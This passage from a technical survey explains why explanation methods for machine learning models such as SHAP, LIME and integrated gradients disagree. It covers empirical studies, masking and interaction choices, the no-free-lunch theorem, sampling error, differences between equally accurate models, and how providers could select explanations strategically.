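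Two random rankings of $d$ features put the same feature at a given rank with probability $1/d$, so their expected rank agreement is $1/d$ for every $k$. Rank agreement on COMPAS fell as $k$ grew. Since chance agreement does not change with $k$, the explainers agreed more about the first places than about later ones. Rank agreement was also lower on the German credit data than on COMPAS, but some of that drop may come only from German credit having 20 features, which lowers the chance level from 0.14 to 0.05.

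A comparison of explanations also needs to allow for how much an explainer's results vary between runs on the same input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first runs SHAP and LIME repeatedly on unchanged inputs with different random seeds, and counts a later change in the scores as large only if it exceeds 95 per cent of the differences between those runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that repeated SHAP runs could give scores of almost the same size but different sets of top features. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement they measured.

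### Measurements on tables, text and images

The study compared six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. It applied them to models trained on four datasets: COMPAS, German credit, a collection of news articles, and the ImageNet photographs. The text model was an LSTM, a recurrent network, and the image model was ResNet-18. Both designs were old by 2022, so the text and image results are weak evidence about current models.

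On COMPAS, agreement depended heavily on which two explainers were compared. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, because of how each pair's formulas are related. Agreement between explainers from different pairs was much weaker. For 14 of the 15 possible pairs, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning the two explainers tended to rank those defendants' features in opposite orders.

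Explainers disagreed more on the news texts. The comparison used the top 11 words, around a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, so more than nine in ten of the top places didn't match. Random rankings of a 44-word text would score lower, at about 0.02. Even plain gradient and gradient times input shared only 61 per cent of their top words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other explainers was 0.27, and KernelSHAP's was 0.11.

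On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 per cent of their top features, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the size of the features matters, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of the picture and the gradient methods scored single pixels. Size may well matter, since the segments came from outlines of whole objects and most photographs contain only a few of those, which leaves little room for different rankings. But the two pairs differ in explainer as well as feature size. Separating the two effects would require adding up the pixel scores within each segment and comparing the gradient methods again.

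Krishna and colleagues also suggest that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model. On tabular data, explainers disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. The number of features had less effect. In an additional test on tables with 7 to 128 features, agreement did not change drastically overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other explainers on the largest table.

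How much of this counts as disagreement is debatable. Sarpong and Commey argue that a difference between two explainers is informative only if they share the same masking, baseline and perturbations. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. This is right about the formulas, but the practical problem remains. The interviewees used both kinds of score to identify the features behind a prediction, and they got different answers.

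### Newer models

Recent studies find the same problem in much newer models. Zhou and colleagues explained three genomic foundation models, large networks pretrained on DNA. The models predicted whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA, and each position in the sequence was a feature. The five explainers were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, in silico mutagenesis, and the categorical Jacobian. In silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time and records the effect. The categorical Jacobian measures how much a change at one position affects the model's predictions at the others.

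The average rank correlation was below 0.4 for every pair. In silico mutagenesis and LIME had the highest, at 0.37, while integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian were at −0.02. Ranking every position may overstate the disagreement, because the pattern a protein recognises is usually shorter than 20 letters and the order of the unimportant positions is probably close to random. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the top 20 positions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses the same index for the top 20 tokens of a text.

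The highest Jaccard index was 0.49, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which means they shared about two-thirds of their top positions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that explainers agree on fewer than half of the most important positions, but the Jaccard index is lower than feature agreement for the same pair of lists. For example, two lists of 20 with 13 positions in common have a feature agreement of 0.65 and a Jaccard index of $13/27 = 0.48$.

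Comparisons of explainers on tabular data still usually involve SHAP and LIME. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used each to rank the features of a credit-risk model over the whole dataset. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but Kendall's tau for those eight was only 0.43, so 20 of the 28 pairs of features were in the same order. LIME ranked owning one's home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Reporting only the 80 per cent overlap would have hidden these differences. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME visually, found that the explainers sometimes disagreed about whether a given range of a feature's values raised or lowered the prediction.

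*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) provides a large comparison of explainers on language models, although its main aim was to find out whether a model's written explanation draws on the same words of the question as its answer. The study used multiple-choice questions and two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

1. The model answers a question, and an explainer scores how much each token of the question contributed to the answer.
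2. The model writes five different explanations of its answer, and the explainer scores the tokens again for each one.
3. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores measures how consistent each explanation is with the answer.

They did this with LIME and with layer integrated gradients, which applies integrated gradients to an internal layer of the network. On a dataset of common-sense questions, the larger model's average consistency was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with layer integrated gradients.

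Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the more consistent explanations. The gains carried over to other datasets, but training for consistency under LIME did not improve consistency under layer integrated gradients, or the reverse. So anyone who uses attribution scores as a training target is also choosing one explainer's definition of relevance. However, the experiment compares the explainers only indirectly, through the consistency of written explanations rather than the explainers' top tokens for the same answer.

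A similar pattern appears in training data attribution, which scores training examples instead of features. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 such methods for language models. Methods from the same family, such as those that compare gradients, gave similar rankings, but methods from different families were not interchangeable.

### One explainer with five kinds of mask

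A single explainer can give conflicting results when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) used one method, removing image patches, and changed only how they filled the gaps and what shape the gaps had. They had trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, to mark flooded areas in satellite radar images. The data were about 450 images from eleven floods.

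Let $A$ be the area that the model labels as water, and $y_p$ the probability of water at pixel $p$. The score of patch $i$ is the average drop in that probability when something else replaces the patch:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p \,\in\, A \text{ outside patch } i}\big[y_p(x) - y_p(\hat x_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the image with the patch replaced and $N_i$ is the number of pixels in the sum. The sum leaves out the patch itself, so the score measures how the patch affects the model's recognition of the rest of the water. A positive score means that the patch helped this recognition, and a negative score means that it hindered it.

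Schlegel and Hänsch tried five replacements: the lowest value in the image channel, the mean of the non-water background, a random constant based on the surrounding pixels, a patch from another image, and the patch's own pixels in shuffled order. For images with wide rivers and a lot of water, three of these gave three different accounts:

| Replacement | Score of water patches | Score of background patches |
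|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | Mostly positive, but lower than background | Positive |
| Background mean | Positive | Negative |
| Shuffled pixels | Negative | Positive |

According to the second row, the model relies on water and land interferes with its predictions, but the third row indicates the reverse for the same model and images.

The replacements have these effects because each one adds something to the image as well as removing something. Water reflects little radar back to the satellite, so a patch filled with the lowest value resembles water. On land, such a patch creates a false pond and disturbs the prediction, so the land gets a high score. Shuffling keeps all the pixel values and changes only their arrangement. This makes little difference in the middle of a lake but a great deal at the shore, so the resulting maps highlight the edges of the water. The other two replacements,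 averaged over repeated draws, gave maps much like those for the background mean, because most of the pixels they draw from are background.

The size and shape of the patch also affect the score. The largest squares, 128 pixels wide, covered a sixteenth of the image and received the highest scores because they removed more. A narrow river scored differently when a large square removed it together with its banks than when the patch followed its outline.

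Schlegel and Hänsch divided the test images into five groups and found that, with the background mean as the replacement, water could get positive scores in one group and negative scores in another. Part of that contrast arises because they picked the groups from a plot that used those scores as input, so images with different signs were likely to end up in different groups. The reversal in the table doesn't have this problem, because it compares different replacements on one group. The study compares the maps by eye and with histograms instead of the six measures, so it has no overall figure for the disagreement.

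### Which explanation people rely on

Krishna and colleagues also tested what people do when two explanations conflict. The participants were 13 academics and 12 people from industry, and 12 of the 25 had already taken part in the interviews. Each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network's predictions, drawn from the 15 possible pairings of explainers. For each pair, they rated how far the explanations agreed and said which one they would rely on, or chose "it depends".

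In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose the examples, so this figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is. The main text describes selecting cases with strong disagreement, but an appendix describes picking the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair, which would be the case with the most agreement. The appendix probably contains an error.

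When they saw a disagreement, people chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time it was on offer and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. Krishna and colleagues sorted the reasons for choosing an explanation into three main groups:

- **The method's reputation (33 per cent).** Participants referred to the theory behind a method, its stability or how recent it was, often without mentioning the explanations in front of them.
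- **Intuition (32 per cent).** One explanation fitted what they expected, for example by giving weight to the number of prior offences.
- **The type of data (23 per cent).** They regarded LIME and SHAP as the right methods for tables.

None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. A method's reputation is some reason to expect it to work well in general, although the theory behind SHAP doesn't specify how to do the masking, as the first section explained. Choosing by intuition is more harmful, because people often use explanations to check whether a model has learned something it shouldn't have. Someone who always picks the explanation that looks sensible will tend to discard the one that would have revealed such a problem. One participant instead took an explanation in which only age and race mattered as a possible sign of biased data.

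The study's best-known figure, that 86 per cent of participants resolve disagreements with ad hoc rules or don't know how to, is based on 14 people. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explainers in their work, 19 of those answered the question about disagreement, and 14 of those had come across it. Seven of the 14 described personal rules, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation, five had no clear way of deciding, and two said they would use a measure of faithfulness. The first two groups, 12 people in all, make up the 86 per cent. The study shows that experienced people lacked an agreed procedure in 2022, but the sample is too small for the exact percentage to mean much.

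### When someone benefits from the choice

The data scientists in these studies wanted to understand their own models. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this a cooperative context, where several explanations can be useful because everyone wants the most informative one. In an adversarial context, interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan may have to explain the decision to an applicant who wants to challenge it as discriminatory. The bank usually produces the explanation itself and has a reason to choose one that gives the applicant no grounds for a challenge.

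*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways a provider can manipulate explanations without changing the model or the training data. The provider can switch to another explanation method, change the settings of the same method, or rerun a method that has a random component until it produces a convenient explanation. For example, if postcode is the top feature in 80 per cent of runs, ten runs have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one explanation with a different top feature.

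The settings include the reference data from which SHAP draws its masked values. Bordt and colleagues show in a toy example with two population groups that changing this dataset can shift almost all of the credit from one feature to another. The arithmetic is easy to follow for a linear model. Suppose a bank computes a score as $2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{district}$, with income in tens of thousands and district equal to 1 for residents of one particular district. An applicant from that district earns 20,000. The average income is 30,000 among all applicants, a fifth of whom live in the district, and 25,000 among the residents alone. With marginal masking, each SHAP value is the weight times the difference from the reference average:

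| Reference data | Income | District |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $2(2-3) = -2$ | $-3(1-0.2) = -2.4$ |
| District residents only | $2(2-2.5) = -1$ | $-3(1-1) = 0$ |

Living in the district is the main reason for the low score when the reference group is all applicants, but it disappears as a reason when the group includes only residents. Both rows show correct SHAP values, and the bank could defend the second as a comparison with similar people. The practice is hard to challenge because nobody has to state anything false.

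Much of the literature on strategic choice concerns counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would have altered the decision. Many such changes usually exist. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German credit data. Goethals and colleagues applied ten counterfactual algorithms to one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm found no counterfactual. Of the other nine, one suggested opening a bank account, while another suggested acquiring other investments and did not include a bank account.

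Goethals and colleagues conclude that switching algorithms can bring any feature into the explanation. For this applicant that is only weakly true, because four of the 14 features, including sex, appear only in the result of an algorithm that changed all 14 at once and set the applicant's age to 278. Leaving a feature out is much easier. Some algorithms, such as DiCE, let the user list the features that may change, and a provider who leaves sex and ethnicity off the list will never return an explanation that mentions them. There can also be an innocent reason to do this, since advice to change one's sex would be useless to an applicant.

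A bank can also influence the explanation earlier, through its choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. An outsider would find it hard to argue that the bank should have used the other model.

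Hiding discrimination is the most studied motive for selecting explanations, but Goethals and colleagues list several others. A manufacturer could choose the explanation of an accident that blames the driver. A lender could give practical advice to the applicants it wants and impractical advice, such as doubling their income, to the rest. A recruitment platform could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have helped, next to an advertisement for a Python course. These scenarios are hypothetical. Both papers show that providers can select explanations, but neither shows how often they do. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines how to recognise such selection.

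Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require providers to disclose their explanation method and its settings, so that providers can't change them from case to case. Bordt and colleagues doubt that explanations are worth regulating, because an examiner can only check whether an explanation reflects the model by running the model on their own inputs, and an examiner who can do that would do better to test the decisions directly. In the bank example, the examiner could change only the applicant's district and see the score rise by 3, whichever reference data the bank had used for its explanation.

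## Why explainers disagree about the same prediction

Two explainers can score the same prediction differently because they mask features differently, divide up interactions differently, or use different ranges of inputs and different scales. In each case, the explainers measure different things about the model, and both scores can be right. Many explainers also estimate their scores from random samples, which adds error. More samples reduce this error, but not the disagreement that comes from measuring different things.

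### Approximating the model in different places

Han and colleagues treat an explainer as a procedure that fits a simple function $g$ to the model $f$ around the input $x_0$. It needs a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, which determines the perturbed inputs, and a loss $\ell$, which measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on each of them:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

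Here $\xi$ is the random perturbation. For the eight explainers covered, $g$ is linear and its weights are the attribution scores. Masking always means setting a feature to zero.

| Explainer | Perturbed inputs | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Input plus vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Slope of the model |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slope |
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Output |
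| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from zero to the input | Slope |
| Gradient times input | Points on that line right next to the input | Slope |
| LIME | Masked copies, weighted by closeness to the input | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Masked copies with Shapley weights | Output |
| Removal of one feature | Copies with a single feature masked | Drop in output |

C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of masking features. With enough samples, it gives the same scores as SmoothGrad without taking any derivatives. SmoothGrad's weights minimise the average squared distance to the gradients at the noisy copies of the input, so they are the mean of those gradients. C-LIME's least-squares weights are $\mathbb{E}[f(x_0+\xi)\,\xi]/\sigma^2$, where $\xi$ is the noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. By Stein's lemma, these weights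 also equal the mean gradient.

The first three explainers in the table measure the model's slope, and the other five measure contributions to the output. For a linear model $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the first group returns the weights $w_i$ and the second returns the products $w_i x_i$. For example, if $f = 3a + b$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, the gradient ranks $a$ first, with scores of 3 and 1, while integrated gradients ranks $b$ first, with scores of 3 and 10. Both rankings are correct, because a small change in $a$ affects the output more than an equal change in $b$, but $b$ accounts for 10 of the 13 points of output.

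Explainers on the same scale should therefore agree more with each other than with the rest. Han and colleagues found this pattern when they explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and so did the five explainers that measure contributions. But the network's test error was only 16 per cent lower than that of linear regression, which suggests that the network was close to linear. For a linear model, the explainers in each group give identical scores. On the news texts in Krishna and colleagues' study, KernelSHAP agreed poorly on average with the other five explainers, even though three of them also measure contributions.

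In a curved model, explainers on the same scale can still differ because they evaluate the model at different inputs. In the earlier example, the function is flat at the input, so gradient times input misses the feature but integrated gradients doesn't. Sarpong and Commey give a smoother example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, where gradient times input gives a score of 0.034 and integrated gradients gives 0.993.

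Han and colleagues point out that masking can also miss periodic functions. For $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 0 both at the input and at the baseline of 0, so removal, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients all return 0, while the gradient is −3.14. The prediction is very sensitive to the feature even though the feature makes no net difference compared with the baseline.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

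An explanation that fits one neighbourhood well may fit another badly. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the permitted kind, such as a linear function, can achieve over the whole input space:

$$d = \min_{g}\,\max_{x}\;\text{error}(g, x)$$

However small an explanation's error is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input in which its largest error is at least $d$. The proof constructs one:

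1. Find the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ at which the explanation $g^*$ has its largest error.
2. Take the points on the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the new neighbourhood.
3. The largest error in this neighbourhood is the largest error $g^*$ makes anywhere. It can't be below $d$, because no permitted function has a worst-case error below $d$.

For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and suppose we want to explain the prediction at 0. The gradient there is 0, so the explanation is a flat line at 0. This line is off by at most 0.01 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, but by 1 at $x = 1$. The straight line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range is the constant ½, which is off by at most ½, so $d = ½$.

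When no permitted function can match the model, the theorem rules out an explanation that is best for every neighbourhood. This is weaker than the theorem's name suggests. The second neighbourhood may stretch to inputs that nobody cares about, and all eight explainers could still agree closely around the input in question. If the model is linear, $d$ is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't settle whether anyone can check an explanation's correctness, which is the subject of separate impossibility results.

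In an experiment on the life-expectancy network, Han and colleagues perturbed the features that each explainer ranked lowest and recorded how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. The five explainers that measure contributions did best when they set those features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise. Each group did well on the kind of perturbation that its scores describe.

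### How much of an interaction each feature gets

This account treats masking as multiplication by zero, so it leaves out marginal and conditional masking. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) start with the choice of masking and then ask how an explainer handles interactions.

Let $v(S)$ again be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The part of the output that belongs to the set $S$ as a whole, and to none of its smaller subsets, is

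$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L)$$

For a single feature this is $v(i) - v(\varnothing)$, the change in output when that feature alone appears. For a pair it is $v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\varnothing)$, the interaction. Together these parts add up to the prediction. An explainer's score for feature $i$ is then the feature's own part plus a share of every interaction that involves it:

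$$\phi_i = \Delta(i) + \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S|\ge 2} w_S\,\Delta(S)$$

With $w_S = 0$ the score is the pure effect, which ignores interactions. With $w_S = 1/|S|$ it is the Shapley value, which splits each interaction equally among its members. With $w_S = 1$ it is the full effect, which gives the whole interaction to every member.

Removing one feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline value measures its full effect. PredDiff also measures the full effect, but with conditional masking. The versions of SHAP all compute the Shapley value but mask features differently. A partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output as one feature varies, displays the pure effect with marginal masking.

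Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that LIME and some gradient methods only partly fit this scheme. For instance, the share of an interaction that LIME gives each feature depends on LIME's kernel width, a setting that the scheme doesn't include.

A feature's score can change sign depending on how much of its interactions with other features the explainer includes. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which it rated as positive. The pure effect of "but" was negative because the word by itself lowers the rating. Its Shapley value and full effect were positive because they also include its strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". SHAP would therefore give "but" a positive score, while an explainer that reports pure effects would give it a negative one.

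### One prediction with four features

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build on this decomposition and illustrate it with the model

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

$X_1$ follows a standard normal distribution. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. $X_4$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X_3$ and variance 1. The other features are independent of one another, and the average output is 0.

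When all four features equal 1, the prediction is 6. With marginal masking, revealing $X_1$ alone gives $3 \cdot 1 \cdot X_2$ averaged over $X_2$, so its pure effect is 0. If every other feature is already present, masking $X_1$ lowers the output by 3, which is its full effect. Its Shapley value is 1.5, halfway between the two. Depending on the explainer, an auditor checking whether the model uses $X_1$ could conclude that it has no effect or that it accounts for half of the prediction.

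The same calculation for every feature and both kinds of masking gives:

| Feature | Marginal: pure | Marginal: Shapley | Marginal: full | Conditional: pure | Conditional: Shapley | Conditional: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1.5 | **3** | 0 | 1.5 | **3** |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 1.5 | **3** | 0 | 1.5 | **3** |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** | **1.62** | 0.24 |
| $X_4$ | **2** | **2** | 2 | 2.76 | 1.38 | 0 |

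Even if both explainers compute exact Shapley values, one ranks $X_4$ first and the other ranks $X_3$ first. An explainer that reports full effects ranks $X_1$ and $X_2$ first under either kind of masking.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two explainers use the same masking, the gap between their scores consists only of interaction terms. The proof takes one subtraction. Both scores contain the same $\Delta(i)$, which cancels and leaves

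$$\phi_i^{(1)} - \phi_i^{(2)} = \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S|\ge 2} \big(w_S^{(1)} - w_S^{(2)}\big)\,\Delta(S)$$

$X_1$ interacts only with $X_2$, and that interaction is worth 3, so weights of 0, ½ and 1 give $X_1$ scores of 0, 1.5 and 3. If there were no interactions, the three kinds of score would be equal.

Herbinger and colleagues say that explainers disagree only because of masking and the way they handle interactions. This is true partly by definition, because they count a difference as disagreement only if it comes from one of these two sources. Their definition excludes the conflict between a gradient and a Shapley value for a curved function of a single feature, which involves no interaction and can persist with the same baseline.

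### When features depend on each other

$X_4$ enters the model as the linear term $2X_4$ and doesn't interact with any other variable. All three kinds of score are 2 with marginal masking, but they range from 0 to 2.76 with conditional masking, because $X_4$ also carries information about $X_3$.

The pure effect under conditional masking is $2x_4 + \mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_4 = x_4]$. If $X_4 = 1$, the chance that $X_3 = 1$ rises from 50 to 88 per cent, so the expected value of $X_3$ rises from 0 to 0.76 and the score from 2 to 2.76. The full effect is $2x_4 - 2x_3$, because a person who knows that $X_3 = 1$ already expects $X_4$ to be 1, so learning the actual value of $X_4$ adds nothing at this input.

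These scores are all correct, but they measure different things about $X_4$. The marginal score, 2, is how much the output changes if $X_4$ moves from its average to 1 and nothing else changes. The conditional pure effect, 2.76, is how much higher we should expect the prediction to be once we learn $X_4$ and nothing else. The conditional full effect, 0, is how much $X_4$ adds to the prediction if we already know the other features.

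A second theorem from Herbinger and colleagues gives the source of the gap. Let $r$ be the density ratio, which compares how likely a set of masked values is given the features in $S$ with how likely it is overall. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) - v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-1)\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where the average is over marginal draws. When the features are independent, $r$ is always 1 and the gap disappears. For $X_4 = 1$, the ratio is 1.76 for $X_3 = 1$ and 0.24 for $X_3 = -1$. The formula gives 0.76, the difference between the two pure effects. Herbinger and colleagues use these results to divide a dataset into regions where different explanations agree.

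The theorem about interactions also holds for conditional masking, but "interaction" then has a wider meaning. Revealing $X_3$ alone raises the expected output by 3, revealing $X_4$ alone raises it by 2.76, and revealing both raises it by only 3. The interaction is therefore $3 - 3 - 2.76 = -2.76$. The model only adds the two features, so this interaction comes from overlapping information in the data. A user who sees a large interaction under conditional masking can't conclude that the model does anything more than add the features.

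Fumagalli and colleagues tested a more extreme case with four normally distributed features and the formula $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, which leaves out the fourth feature. When the correlation between every pair of features was 0.9, the unused feature's pure effect under conditional masking was about as high as the others', and all the full effects were small. At the input where every feature equals 1, the definitions give pure effects of about 6.4 for the unused feature and 6.5 for each of the others, and full effects of 0 for the unused feature and about 0.14 for $x_1$. Neither effect would help someone find the features in the formula by looking for large scores, although the full effect is at least exactly zero for the unused one.

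Fumagalli and colleagues show that for a linear model, marginal masking gives the same scores as a fixed baseline set to each feature's average. Marginal and conditional masking are equivalent when features are independent, but features in real tables rarely are, so users can't assume that choosing between these two leaves the scores unchanged.

### Sampling error

Suppose an explainer estimates the pure effect of $X_1$ from $m$ randomly drawn rows of data. For each row, it subtracts the model's output from the output with $X_1$ set to 1, which leaves $3X_2(1 - X_1)$. The standard deviation of this difference is about 4.2, so the standard error of the average is $4.2/\sqrt{m}$. With 100 rows the standard error is 0.42, and two runs can easily give $X_1$ opposite signs. With 10,000 rows it is 0.04. The estimate approaches 0 as the sample grows, while an estimate of the full effect approaches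 3.

Sampling error is therefore the only one of these causes that more computation can fix. It affects LIME and KernelSHAP, which usually sample their masks, but not TreeSHAP or plain gradients, which involve no sampling. Han and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations don't test the fitted linear function on held-out perturbed copies, so the function can overfit when there are few copies.

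Running an explainer twice reveals only the numerical errors that vary between runs. Integrated gradients with too few steps makes the same error each time. Comparing the result with a much longer run reveals both kinds of error.

### Checking a disagreement step by step

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for finding out what lies behind a disagreement:

1. Check that both explainers score the same features and explain the same output.
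2. Compare their masking, including any baseline.
3. Measure each explainer's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the first three checks find no difference that could account for it.

The first step is easy to overlook for classifiers, which produce both a probability and the corresponding log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are $2a + 2b$, the baseline is $a = b = 0$, and the prediction to be explained is at $a = b = 1$. In log-odds, the pure and full effects of $a$ are both 2. The probability is 0.50 at the baseline, 0.88 with one feature present and 0.98 with both, so in probability the pure effect of $a$ is 0.38 and its full effect is 0.10. An explainer that reports pure effects and one that reports full effects would therefore agree on the log-odds but differ by a factor of almost four on the probability.

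The protocol does not check how the explainers handle interactions. In the four-feature example, the scores of 0, 1.5 and 3 for $X_1$ are all exact, concern the same output, and use the same features and marginal masking. They would pass the first three steps and count as a substantive disagreement, although they differ only in the weight they give to a single interaction. A user should therefore ask what share of each interaction an explainer gives to a feature. For gradient methods, the user also needs to ask which inputs the gradients come from and whether the scores measure slopes or contributions.

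Two explainers that match in all of these respects compute the same quantity for the same model, so any remaining difference must come from numerical error or a bug in the code. If they still disagree after the protocol, that is a reason to look for a choice that the checks missed, not evidence that there are two conflicting reasons for the prediction.

### When the models differ

A single explainer can also give different explanations for two equally accurate models. Both explanations can be faithful, because the models may compute different functions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens on 24 tabular datasets. It trained four kinds of tree ensemble (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and logistic regression, with three random seeds each, and compared SHAP scores on the cases that all five models put in the same class,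 about 68 per cent of the total.

In 35 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' scores was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. Sampling error seems too small to explain these disagreements, since repeated runs on the same model had a variance of 0 for TreeSHAP and 0.007 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.145 between models.

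On the Adult census data, XGBoost and logistic regression differed in at least one of their top three features, the ones people are most likely to read about, for 199 of 200 people whom they classified identically. XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would notice a problem in the logistic regression explanation but miss it in the XGBoost one. XGBoost may have got much of the same information from the relationship column, which includes the values "husband" and "wife".

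Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions. With marginal masking, a linear model's SHAP value for a feature doesn't depend on the values of the other features. Trees can learn that the effect of one feature depends on another, and their SHAP values then include a share of that interaction. More data won't remove the difference, because a linear model can't learn the interaction without added interaction terms.

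This mechanism is sound, but the measured gap probably includes other effects. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the explainer changed along with the model, and the two may differ in masking or in the output they explain. A smaller check used LIME for every model. On five of the datasets, the average correlation was 0.66 between tree ensembles and 0.58 between trees and logistic regression, a gap of 0.08 compared with 0.26 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but a mismatch between the two SHAP methods could also have widened the gap in the main study.

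Another experiment, presented as the study's central result, compared explanations of XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their correlation was exactly 1, compared with 0.37 between explanations of XGBoost and logistic regression. By default, XGBoost doesn't sample rows or columns at random, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. If so, the perfect correlation doesn't show how much explanations vary within one type of model.

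"The same prediction" is also a loose condition here, because it means only the same class. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and consider two linear models, with scores $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$, that predict "high" when their score exceeds 2.5. Both predict "high" only when $a = b = 1$, so they agree on every possible input. With a baseline of zero, the SHAP values for $a$ and $b$ at that input are 2 and 1 in the first model, and 1 and 2 in the second. The two models rank the features in opposite orders even though both are linear.

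Results for neural networks also suggest that model type only partly accounts for the disagreement. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, hardly more than the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree ensemble. Thackshanaramana suspects that training runs from different starting points lead to different solutions, but did not test this.

Matching the masking, interactions and sample size makes a comparison of explainers fairer, but it can't resolve a difference between models, which could still use different features. A lender explaining a decision needs an explanation of the model that made it. For a researcher who wants to know which features matter in the world, a conflict between equally accurate models is a sign that the data may not determine the answer.

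## How disagreement carries over into global explanations

A global score averages local scores over hundreds or thousands of predictions. Averaging tends to cancel random errors, but it usually doesn't cancel disagreements caused by differences in definition, because two explainers that measure different things at each input will also have different averages.

### What more data can fix

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that most global scores, including the mean absolute SHAP value, are sample averages. If the inputs are a random sample, each score converges to its value for the whole population. Its standard error is $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$'s absolute scores and $n$ is the number of inputs, so quadrupling the inputs halves it. They use the standard error to test,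 at a chosen confidence level, whether the top $K$ features are the ones the same explainer would rank highest with unlimited samples. The test doesn't compare one explainer with another.

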